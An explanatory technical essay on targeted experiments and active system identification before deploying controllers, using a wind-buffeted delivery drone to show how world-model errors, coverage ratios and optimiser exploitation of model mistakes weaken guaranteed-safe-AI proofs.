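# Targeted experimentation and active system identification before deployment

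## What must be checked before deployment, and why existing data may not do

Targeted experimentation before deployment means running planned tests on a real system to make a predictive model of it accurate in the conditions that a new controller or AI system will meet. Active system identification is the part of this work that builds the model. Engineers choose the inputs, record how the system responds, and fit equations or a neural network to the record. The methods come mostly from control engineering. They are also used in AI safety, where some researchers want to prove, before an AI system acts, that it will stay within stated limits. Such a proof is about a model of the world, so even if the proof has no errors, the AI system can still do harm if the model is wrong in the situations it gets into.

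### A drone in calm air and in gusts

An operator might want to fly a four-rotor delivery drone between buildings, where the wind gusts, using a controller that engineers tuned in still air. The drone's *state* is whatever one must know at a given moment to predict the next. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) uses position, velocity and orientation; for this drone, the state should also include the surrounding wind, even if no onboard instrument measures it. The *action* is the command sent to the motors. *PI-WAN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of drone models in wind, uses total thrust and three rates of turn. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and a *world model* approximates that rule. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *candidate policy* is the one proposed for deployment, here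 the controller tuned in still air.

Suppose the drone makes many flights of $T$ steps under a policy $\pi$. The *visitation distribution* is the share of steps it spends in each state $s$ while taking each action $a$:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The states a system visits depend on its policy and its surroundings. A drone hovering in calm air stays nearly level. In wind, it has to lean to hold its position, so it spends its time at angles that rarely occur in calm-air logs. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, flew a real 2.6 kg drone in front of a wall of 1,296 fans and recorded shifts in the distributions of pitch angle and aerodynamic force as they changed the wind speed.

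They also measured how wind affects a conventional controller on a figure-eight course. Its root-mean-square position error was 11.9 cm in still air and 10.7 cm in a steady wind of 4.2 m/s, so a team that stopped testing there would have seen no sign of trouble. The error rose to 23.9 cm in a steady wind of 12.1 m/s, and to 31.2 cm when the wind varied between about 6 and 11 m/s. The varying wind caused a larger error even though it was weaker, so variation matters as well as speed, and tests in steady wind alone would have missed the worst case.

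Tracking error measures the controller's performance, though, and the model's accuracy is a separate matter. Wang and colleagues measured that accuracy directly in simulation. They flew seven paths, trained models on five and held back two. A neural network that learned from data alone predicted acceleration to within 0.007 to 0.021 m/s² on the five training paths. On the other two, a warped ellipse and a stretched figure-eight, its errors were 0.48 and 0.68 m/s², about 44 times larger on average, even though neither path is an unusual manoeuvre. Adding a penalty for departing from textbook physics reduced the errors on the new paths to 0.20 and 0.48 m/s², but made those on the training paths two and a half to five times larger. The errors on the new paths were still larger than those on the training paths.

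A new policy can change the states a drone visits even if the weather stays the same. In *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation*, Joshi and Kumar (2026) trained a small network on 40 flights under the old controller to correct a simulated drone's wind drift. With the correction switched on, the drone passes through states that are not in the training set. Joshi and Kumar list this as their first limitation and propose retraining on flights under the corrected controller.

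A controller can work well in conditions it was not trained on. Joshi and Kumar's correction roughly halved the drift in a wind 30% above its training range, just as it did inside the range. The controller in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) coped with 10 m/s winds, five times its training maximum. O'Connell and colleagues trained theirs in winds up to 6.1 m/s, and at 12.1 m/s its error was 9.4 cm, compared with 23.9 cm for the conventional controller. But the researchers learned this by testing in those winds, and the training data alone could not have shown it. Joshi and Kumar's result also rests on a single constant wind speed. And feedback corrects many mistakes in flight, so a drone can track its path well even when its model predicts badly.

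### Noise, ignorance and the source of the data

Some prediction error would remain even with a perfect model, because turbulence buffets the drone in ways no one can foresee. That part is random noise. The rest is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data and which more data can reduce. Chiuso (2015), in *Regularization and Bayesian Learning in Dynamical Systems*, gives the split for a linear model with true coefficients $g$, estimates $\hat g$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$:

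$$\text{mean squared error} = \mathbb{E}\lVert g-\hat g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The formula assumes that test inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so that an error in any coefficient counts equally. For inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the first term becomes $\mathbb{E}[(g-\hat g)^\top \Sigma\, (g-\hat g)]$, so existing data can hide an error that matters under other conditions. Suppose one coefficient is off by 0.5, and the input it multiplies has a variance of only 0.001 in calm air. The mistake adds 0.00025 to the squared error, which is too little to detect above the noise. In gusts, the same input has a variance of 4, and the same mistake adds 1.

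Whether a disturbance counts as noise or as a gap in knowledge depends on what the model is meant to capture. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) separates lasting effects, such as a wind field or a payload, from brief shocks, such as a gust strike or a motor failure, and lets the drone's online learner adapt only to the lasting ones. That is sensible for a learner in flight, but a safety guarantee has to cover the shocks as well. Each gust may be random, but engineers can measure how hard and how often gusts strike, which they may not know beforehand.

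*Passive data* are the records from ordinary operation. A year of deliveries in calm air produces many measurements of the same few states, and a second year just adds more of them. Calm-air data can still be right for another purpose. *HDVIO2.0* (2025) deliberately recorded flights with no external forces on the drone to model the drone's own aerodynamics and systematic errors. Those recordings would be poor evidence about gusts.

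Datasets gathered on purpose can be far smaller. O'Connell and colleagues flew a randomised path for two minutes at each of six wind speeds, collecting 36,000 measurements in 12 minutes. They could learn so much from so little data partly because of the conditions they chose and partly because their learning method was designed to separate effects common to all winds from those specific to one. However, the data covered only steady winds.

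### System identification

System identification means building a model of a dynamic system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Chiuso traces the name to a 1956 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. In 1965 Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin laid the field's statistical foundation with maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. The International Federation of Automatic Control began a series of symposia on it in 1967. From the 1970s, criteria such as Hirotugu Akaike's penalised models for having too many parameters. More recently, Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about plausible models, have returned to favour. Experiment design has its own literature, including the recent *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026).

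*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* combines a physics model with a neural correction that is learned during flight, expressly to avoid precise identification beforehand. This may be enough for performance, but it comes too late for a guarantee, because someone has to decide whether the first gusty flight may go ahead before the correction has been trained on any gusts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

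The most explicit proposal for resting AI safety on such models comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, carries a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Formally it maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. A set with more than one member expresses doubt about which distribution is right.
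- The *safety specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the drone it might be the probability of staying within half a metre of the planned path for the whole flight.
- The *verifier* computes or bounds that number and supplies evidence for it, ideally a proof that others can check.

The verifier establishes that the policy meets the specification in the model, without testing the real drone. The definition therefore also requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to be conservative where possible. These effects include the behaviour of people on the pavement below, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours.

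Testing the drone is not enough, they argue, because a test result holds only while conditions stay like those of the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, and then other drivers may get used to it and start to drive more aggressively around it. They advise designers to assume that such shifts will happen. Their own proposal has the same weakness, because a world model fitted to data from one set of conditions can also fail when conditions change. They acknowledge that many learning methods are prone to confident mistakes in novel situations.

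Critics could go further and doubt that anyone can model a complicated world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can account for the model's uncertainty, that an AI can reliably execute dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model, and that every safety method rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. The third reply seems right. The second shows at most that an accurate model is possible, but an operator needs to have one before launch.

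In some cases, engineers can reduce the need for new data by requiring in the specification that the system stay where the model is known to be accurate. The drone, for example, would fly only in winds they have measured. This restriction makes the system less useful, and it fails if a gust exceeds the measured range during a flight. The proposal therefore includes a monitor that checks for signs of model error during operation and a backup controller that takes over when needed. Both are worth having, but the backup controller still needs enough time to act and a safe state within reach.

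Building the models is the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a research programme but not yet a method. It argues that an agent should learn and verify at the same time, refining its model as it acts and correcting departures from the specification.

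The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple designed it with a narrow target, the control of physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that the programme would widen to software and hardware verification. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, starts with cybersecurity and leaves physical systems until the tools mature. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. Starting with cybersecurity makes sense for modelling, because a program's source code already describes most of what the program will do, whereas someone has to measure the air around a drone.

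### How a small error per step accumulates

Dalrymple and colleagues put the cost of model error into a footnote. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The policy should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this gives

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

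Over a thousand steps, a proof that was certain in the model supports only 37% confidence in reality. A thousand steps is only 20 seconds of flight at 50 control steps a second, the rate O'Connell and colleagues used.

| Chance of model error per step | Guarantee left after 20 seconds | Guarantee left after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically none |
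| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 84% |

The 37% is a floor, and the real drone may do much better, because a wrong prediction does not always cause a crash. The formula also assumes that $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. If $\epsilon$ is only the overall error rate at each step, the floor can fall to zero, because one flight in a thousand might go wrong at the first step, a different one at the second, and so on until every flight contains an error. If all the errors instead fall on the same flights, 99.9% of flights have none.

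Where $\epsilon$ comes from matters more. Suppose the model errs only when the drone leans hard, and then on one step in ten. Hard leaning takes up 1% of the calm-air logs, so engineers who check the model against those logs find an error rate of 0.001. In gusts the drone leans hard half the time, so the error rate rises to 0.05, and the guarantee is vacuous after 1,000 steps. The model is the same, but the candidate policy visits the bad states 50 times as often as they appear in the data. The largest such factor over all states and actions is the *coverage ratio*.

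### The order of the work

The engineers must first identify the states that the candidate policy will reach and where a wrong prediction could lead them to overlook a crash. Their first answer will be rough, because they have to forecast where the drone will go with the same model whose accuracy is in doubt. Next they design experiments to reduce their uncertainty about those states, perhaps a few minutes of sharp manoeuvres at chosen wind speeds instead of another month of hovering. Then they have to collect the data without losing the drone or hurting anyone, which usually means starting in conditions they know are safe and widening the range as the evidence allows.

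Some states are too dangerous to test in flight, such as a violent gust beside a wall above a crowded street. For these, the engineers have to use a wind tunnel, a scale model or a simulator, and they need a reason to believe that its results apply to real flight. Finally, they use the updated model to predict new flights, then fly them and compare the results with the predictions. If the results differ from the predictions by more than noise can explain, the engineers go back to the experiments or conclude that they have been fitting the wrong kind of model.

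## Finding the states where the model must be accurate

The hard-leaning drone had a coverage ratio of 50. The harm this can do depends on the length of the flight and how serious the consequences of a wrong prediction can be. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) combines these quantities in one bound, which also helps show where an experiment is worth running.

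### How prediction errors become cost errors

Suppose each step of a flight costs 1 if the drone is more than half a metre off its planned path, and 0 otherwise. Ross and Bagnell discount later costs, multiplying a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. This is equivalent to a flight that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it lasts ten steps on average, so its expected total cost is at most 10. The visitation distribution then gives less weight to later steps:

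$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that comes from each state and action, $P$ the real distribution over next states, and $\hat P$ the model's. The bound has three ingredients:

- The coverage ratio is $c = \sup_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$, where $\sup$ picks out the largest value.
- The *one-step prediction error*, $e = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\lVert P(\cdot|s,a)-\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\rVert_1$, is the average gap between real and predicted next-state distributions. Each gap is a sum of absolute differences in probability, so it lies between 0 and 2.
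- The factor $H = \gamma \times \text{cost range}/(1-\gamma)^2$ converts prediction error into cost.

For one fixed policy with real expected cost $J$ and predicted cost $\hat J$,

$$|\hat J - J| \le \frac{cHe}{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cost range of 1, $H$ is 90. If $e = 0.001$ and the data match the policy's visits exactly, so that $c = 1$, the predicted cost is off by at most 0.045. If $c = 100$, the same model with the same score on the data can give a prediction that is off by 4.5, out of a maximum of 10.

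Longer flights make things worse. For $e = 0.001$, the bound as a share of the largest possible cost is:

| Coverage ratio | 10 steps on average | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 50% | no information |
| 100 | 45% | no information | no information |

The last column again represents only 20 seconds of flight. Even with perfect coverage, an error of one part in a thousand leaves half the range possible.

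Part of this growth comes from a loose proof. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions overlap after $t$ steps. If the error is at most $e$ in every state, the overlap is at least $(1-e/2)^t$. This is the same kind of decay as in Dalrymple and colleagues' footnote, with $e/2$ as the chance of an error per step. For $\gamma = 0.999$ and $e = 0.01$, the older bound is 4,995 on a cost that cannot exceed 1,000, and theirs is 833. For $e = 0.001$, the older bound is 499.5 and theirs is 333.

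Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of systems that reaches their bound, so no formula with the same inputs can give a tighter bound. In that pair, one wrong prediction moves the system into a state it never leaves. A crash is such a state, so the worst case is plausible for a drone. But their result requires a limit on the model's error in every state, and a team that tests a model on logs usually has only an average error.

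Even the average is hard to measure, because $e$ compares whole distributions and each flight yields only one next state. Ross and Bagnell therefore bound $e$ by $\sqrt{2k}$, where $k$ is the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood falls short of the true system's. To show that $e$ is at most 0.001 this way, a team would need $k$ to be at most 0.0000005. They can reduce $k$ by fitting the model to maximise likelihood, but they cannot calculate it without knowing how random the real system is.

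### Which errors matter

The fixed-policy bound comes from an exact formula, which can be used to rank states for testing. Write $\hat V(s')$ for the cost that the model predicts from state $s'$ onwards. Then

$$\hat J - J = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big].$$

We get from here to $cHe/2$ by using two worst-case bounds. First, $\hat V$ can vary by at most the cost range divided by $1-\gamma$, so each sum is at most half the prediction gap times that amount. Second, the average gap over the policy's visits is at most $c$ times the average gap over the data.

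The formula itself is less pessimistic, because it weights each prediction error by how often the policy visits the state and how much $\hat V$ differs between the possible next states. If the only cost is a one-time cost of 1 for a crash, $\hat V$ is the model's discounted probability of crashing. Suppose the drone spends half its flight cruising in open air, where the next states differ by 0.0001 in crash probability, and 1% of it leaning hard beside a wall, where they differ by 0.2. For the same prediction gap, the time beside the wall can contribute 40 times as much to the error in the predicted crash risk. An engineer with only one afternoon of flying should therefore spend it near the wall or a substitute for it.

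The coverage ratio doesn't reflect these differences because it takes the worst case over all states, including harmless ones. It is also infinite if the policy ever visits a state missing from the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another form of the bound, which adds a term for how far the evaluated policy's choices diverge from those of the policy that collected the data. This term is useful for a new controller in familiar surroundings. But when the same controller moves from calm air to gusts, the divergence is zero even though the drone visits different states, so a change of weather requires comparing the states themselves.

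### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

So far the policy was fixed in advance. Often, though, engineers compute the candidate policy from the model. Ross and Bagnell call the simplest version *Batch*: collect data, fit a model, and find a policy $\hat\pi$ that is close to optimal in it. They compare it with any other policy $\pi'$, such as an expert pilot's:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\,He.$$

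Here $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the cost of $\hat\pi$ minus the cost of $\pi'$ in the model. A good optimiser keeps this difference near or below zero. The rest of the bound comes from applying the fixed-policy bound twice, because the model may underestimate the cost of $\hat\pi$ and overestimate the cost of $\pi'$. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight.

A team can keep $c_{\pi'}$ small by recording where a good pilot flies, but this doesn't work for $c_{\hat\pi}$ because $\hat\pi$ does not exist until the team has fitted the model. Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions may be the safest choice, but the coverage ratio can then be as large as the number of state–action pairs. Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter has a 21-dimensional state, so cutting each dimension into ten intervals gives $10^{21}$ cells, and a team cannot place a real helicopter in an arbitrary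 cell.

The large ratio is also likely to occur in practice. The model's errors are large in regions with few data, so some of its cost predictions there are much too low. An optimiser minimises predicted cost, so it tends to select those regions. Suppose the drone can choose among 100 routes that all have a real cost of 5. The model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 50 well-tested routes and 1 for the 50 untested routes. The lowest predicted cost will be about 4.8 among the well-tested routes and about 2.75 among the untested ones. The optimiser will therefore select an untested route almost every time, with a predicted cost just over half the real one. The model's errors average zero in this example, so the underestimate comes entirely from choosing the lowest prediction.

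Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models with preference data, describes it as the central vulnerability of planning in a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real system ranks them the other way round. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable on any set of policies in which action probabilities can vary continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies score the same. This holds even when the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

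The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is, and a tiny one may not matter. A second result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits its size. If $\delta$ is half the largest prediction gap in any state, and flights last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, no reversal can exceed about $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ on both sides when costs range from 0 to 1. With a largest gap of 0.001, the limit is 0.05 over ten steps and 500 over a thousand, out of maximum costs of 10 and 1,000. Like the other bounds, it is reassuring for short plans but weak for long ones.

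Where the model must be accurate also depends on how the optimiser searches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared how close plans came to their goal in the model and in the simulator that stood in for reality. In a maze task, a planner that followed the model's gradients kept improving its predicted result but not its result in the simulator, so the gap between them grew as it searched. A slower planner that sampled many plans and kept the best showed practically no gap on the same model. A model that passes an accuracy test with one optimiser may therefore not pass with another.

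Gradients are not always harmful. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also plans with gradients, but reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It attributes this to short prediction horizons and replanning at every step. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes short horizons as a common remedy. They help a controller, which can predict half a second ahead and then correct itself, but not a verifier that must check a whole flight.

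Another remedy is to keep the policy near the data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) reviews three methods that do this: MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, MOPO penalises uncertainty in the model, and COMBO is similarly conservative. These methods reduce the coverage ratio by changing the policy. The paper itself studies a complementary approach, which is to choose new interactions that improve the model. A delivery drone that has to fly in gusts needs some of these new interactions.

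### Forecasting where the policy will go

All these bounds use the real system's visitation distribution, but before the first flight engineers have only the model's forecast of it. That forecast is least reliable when coverage is poor, which is when they most need it. If the cost is 1 in some set of states and 0 elsewhere, the fixed-policy bound limits the error in the forecast share of time spent in those states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.001$, the error is at most 0.45 percentage points if $c = 1$, and 45 points if $c = 100$. In the second case, a drone forecast to lean hard for 5% of the flight could do so for half of it.

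They are not useless, however. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the bound that needs an accurate model only on a set $G$ of states and actions, provided the real system rarely leaves $G$. Nobody can observe beforehand how often it will leave, but the model can supply a limit. If the model's next-state distribution differs from the real one by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in $G$, measured as half the sum of absolute differences, then over $n$ steps

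$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(\text{leave } G) \le \Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{leave } G) + n\varepsilon.$$

This holds because the real and simulated flights can diverge only through a prediction error, and every prediction up to the first exit is made inside $G$. If the model predicts a 2% chance of leaving within 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, the real chance is at most 3%.

So a team can trust the model to predict whether and where the policy leaves the well-tested region $G$, but not what happens afterwards. The states where simulated flights first leave $G$ are a natural choice for the next experiments, which enlarge $G$ and let the team repeat the calculation. The weak point is that the model must be accurate *everywhere* in $G$. Data alone cannot establish that for a continuous set of states, so the team also needs an assumption about how smoothly the dynamics vary between measured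 points.

To look beyond the logged data, engineers can fit several plausible models to the same logs and simulate the candidate policy in each. In one model, drag might rise with the square of airspeed, and in another more slowly, though both match the calm-air logs. If the drone leans at most 20° in one and reaches 45° in the other, the logs are not enough to determine how far it will lean, and the team should test leans up to 45°. *Dream-MPC* suggests such an ensemble as a further defence against exploitation of model errors, citing TD-MPC2, an earlier planner. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since models of the same type fitted to the same logs can share a mistake.

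A *reachable set* supports a stronger claim. It contains every state the system could reach under any disturbance and model error within stated limits. Engineers over-approximate it, including some unreachable states so that they don't miss any reachable ones. Suppose a drone starts on its path, and disturbances push it sideways by at most 0.1 m per step. If the controller shrinks any deviation by 10% each step, the deviation never exceeds 1 m. If the dynamics instead magnify it by 10% each step, the bound after 50 steps is 116 m, which is too large to help choose tests. The method works best when feedback pulls the system back, and its result is only as reliable as the 0.1 m disturbance limit, which the team may not know for gusty conditions.

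Verifiers can narrow the search, since many can return the simulated flights that came closest to violating the specification. If a flight clears a wall by 10 cm, engineers can work out how large a prediction error would eliminate that margin, and at which step. The state at that step is worth testing if the existing data can't rule out an error that large, but not if the error would have to be ten times larger than any plausible one. This focuses effort on states where accuracy could change the decision. It can miss flights that appear to have a wide margin only because the model is wrong about them, so engineers still need the ensemble.

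Finally, a team can fly the candidate policy for a few seconds with a safety pilot ready to take over. Only these flights sample the policy's real visitation distribution. They cover the beginning of a flight well but the rest poorly, and once the pilot intervenes, the data reflect the pilot's control instead of the policy's. A short campaign can also miss rare states. If one flight in a hundred enters a dangerous lean, there is a 37% chance that a hundred independent flights will never enter one.

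### Letting failed flights show where to look

Abbeel and Ng turned this kind of trial into an algorithm. First, a teacher, such as a human pilot flying a helicopter, demonstrates the task. The algorithm fits a model to the data from all flights so far, finds the policy that performs best in the model, and tries it on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. If not, it adds the new flights to the data and fits the model again.

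The method never explores on purpose, but Abbeel and Ng argue that its failures provide the data the model needs. After enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's performance correctly. The optimiser could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the new policy must have looked at least as good in the model. If the new policy then does clearly worse in reality, the model must have overestimated its performance, so the policy must have visited states that the model predicts badly. The new flights provide data from those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate in the states that such policies visit.

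They prove that the number of rounds and demonstrations grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the polynomial is very large. For a toy system with 100 states, four actions and flights of 100 steps, their formula gives more than $10^{17}$ demonstrations to get within 10% of the maximum score. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice, so the result helps explain why the procedure can work but not how many flights to plan. The proof also assumes that the true system is one of the models under consideration, either a finite table of probabilities or a linear function of known features.

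Ross and Bagnell removed that assumption, which matters when there is *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real system. Their method adapts DAgger, an earlier algorithm for imitating experts, and alternates between two sources of data:

1. Fit an initial model and compute a good policy for it.
2. Collect new samples. With probability one half, draw a state and action from an *exploration distribution* $\nu$, such as states an expert visits. Otherwise, fly the current policy from the start, stop at a random step and record what happens there.
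3. Add the samples to all earlier data, refit the model and compute the next policy.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep the policy with the lowest real cost.

The guarantee for the chosen policy is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}} + c_{\pi'}H\bar e,$$

where the bars denote averages over the rounds. The ratio $c_{\hat\pi}$ has gone. In each round, half the samples come from the current policy's own states, so the data cannot be thin where the policy goes. What remains is $c_{\pi'}$, which the team controls by choosing $\nu$ to resemble the flights of a good policy.

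With $\gamma = 0.9$, $c_{\pi'} = 1$, $c_{\hat\pi} = 100$ and an error of 0.001, Batch's bound allows an excess cost of 4.5 and the alternating method's allows 0.09. This comparison somewhat overstates the alternating method's advantage, because $\bar e$ is harder to keep small than $e$. Each model has to predict data that its own policy generates after the fit, including the awkward states. Ross and Bagnell therefore need a learning rule whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For many kinds of model, refitting to all the data achieves this. If the best single model still predicts badly, the bound stays large, but the error shows up in the collected data and the team knows that it needs a different kind of model, whereas Batch can fail without this warning.

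The method depends on having a good $\nu$. An expert can supply one for a helicopter, but for a new kind of system there may be no expert. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows that a good data distribution can exist and still take some learners too many samples to find. Li studies learners that must find the best policy in a given class without assuming that the class contains an optimal one. In some environments, any such learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though one data distribution would cover every policy in the class well, and even if the learner can return to earlier states at will. Li contrasts these learners with methods that learn the values of states and actions, which can exploit good coverage.

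### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the idea in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. One task was to hover in strong random disturbances. The other was to fly four full rotations of a *nose-in funnel*, in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing inwards. They compared the alternating method with Batch and with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They ran the alternating method and Batch with three exploration distributions: the desired path with small random deviations, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with extra noise in the controls. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

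For hovering, each method fitted a linear model and received 100 new samples a round for 50 rounds. A harder variant ran for 100 rounds with the controls delayed by one step. The model used only the current state, so no linear model of that form could describe the delayed system exactly. The funnel experiment used 500 samples a round for 100 rounds.

The alternating method outperformed Batch in all three experiments and with every exploration distribution. In each hovering variant, Batch performed well with only one of the three distributions, whereas the alternating method did well with all three given enough data. In hovering, it even outperformed the expert controller, which Ross and Bagnell had designed by linearising the true equations around a perfect hover. Disturbances pushed the helicopter far from that point, and the alternating method had fitted its linear model to the states the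 helicopter visited. An approximate model can therefore be better than a textbook one if its errors fall in states the system rarely visits.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round. They argue that flights by the learned policies come to outnumber the demonstrations, so a model that cannot fit all the data loses accuracy on the expert's states. Keeping half the data from the exploration distribution prevents this. The experiments support the theory's main point, though they come from one simulator and measure average cost, which can be low even for a policy that occasionally crashes.

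Agrawal and colleagues later applied the same idea to neural world models that predict features of camera images. They ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and retrained the models on the outcomes. Success rates stayed at 76% in a block-pushing task and 80% in a task that involved navigating around a wall, and rose from 68% to 88% in a maze. The retraining did not shrink the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. Training the models instead on slightly perturbed inputs, chosen to make their predictions as inaccurate as possible, raised the three rates to 92%, 96% and 98% without new measurements.

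Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the planner was getting stuck on a jagged surface of predicted outcomes, which the perturbed training smoothed, and that poor coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap. The slower sampling planner's results support this, since it reached 92%, 82% and 92% with the original model. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee has a separate term, $\bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$, for error from poor planning, which more data do not reduce. This error does not arise when the candidate policy is fixed and the team only wants to know how it will behave. But if a team lets an optimiser choose the policy, it should compare the final policy's predicted outcome with its real one, even after many rounds of data collection.

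### Flying policies that nobody has verified

Both algorithms run a policy on the real system before the model is accurate enough to check the policy. Abbeel and Ng thought this much safer than using earlier algorithms such as E³, which deliberately steer a system towards poorly modelled states. For a helicopter, some of those states end in a crash. Their own first crash happened during manual exploration, when a pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. None of the many dozens of optimised policies they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter about like that.

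This is some evidence that optimised policies are gentler than deliberate exploration, but it is not a record of crashes. Optimisation also pulls policies towards states whose danger the model underestimates, so a policy may fly smoothly into a manoeuvre that the model wrongly predicts will be easy. This risk should be highest in the early rounds, when the model is least accurate. The guarantees do not cover it, because they apply to the policy chosen at the end and not to those flown along the way.

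In the hovering experiments, Ross and Bagnell ended a training run whenever the helicopter strayed too far from its hover, because in reality someone would have had to recover it. A simulator can then start the next run, but a pilot or backup controller has to bring a real helicopter back from wherever the learned policy has left it. The cut-off also meant that training recorded no data beyond that distance, whereas the test runs continued for the full 20 seconds. Before using the method on hardware, a team needs a *safe set* (the states or policies that current data and assumptions certify as safe) and a way to stay inside it while the model is still wrong.

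## Measuring how informative an experiment will be

Each test flight takes time and carries some risk, even inside a safe set, so engineers want to know beforehand how much they will learn from it. In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), Kiefer and Wolfowitz asked at which settings an experimenter should take measurements, and what share of them to take at each. This choice is called a *design*. Engineers compare designs by using a model to predict what they would learn from each one, so the comparison depends partly on the model they are trying to improve.

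### Fisher information

Suppose a model gives the probability $p(y|\theta)$ of a measurement $y$ when an unknown parameter has the value $\theta$. The *Fisher information* is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(y|\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative is large if a small change in $\theta$ would make the observed data much more or less probable. Such data distinguish sharply between nearby values of $\theta$. A direct measurement of $\theta$ with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ provides information $1/\sigma^2$. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows that information from independent measurements adds up. Therefore, $n$ of these measurements provide $n/\sigma^2$.

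The *Cramér–Rao bound* converts information into a limit on accuracy. For any estimate $\hat\theta$ that is correct on average,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{F(\theta)}.$$

Suppose a team wants to estimate a policy's crash probability $p$ by counting crashes. Each flight provides information $1/(p(1-p))$. If $p$ is 1%, the team needs at least 9,900 flights to get a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, however they analyse the results. One reason to build a model is that a single safe flight adds little to a crash count but can supply thousands of measurements of forces and angles.

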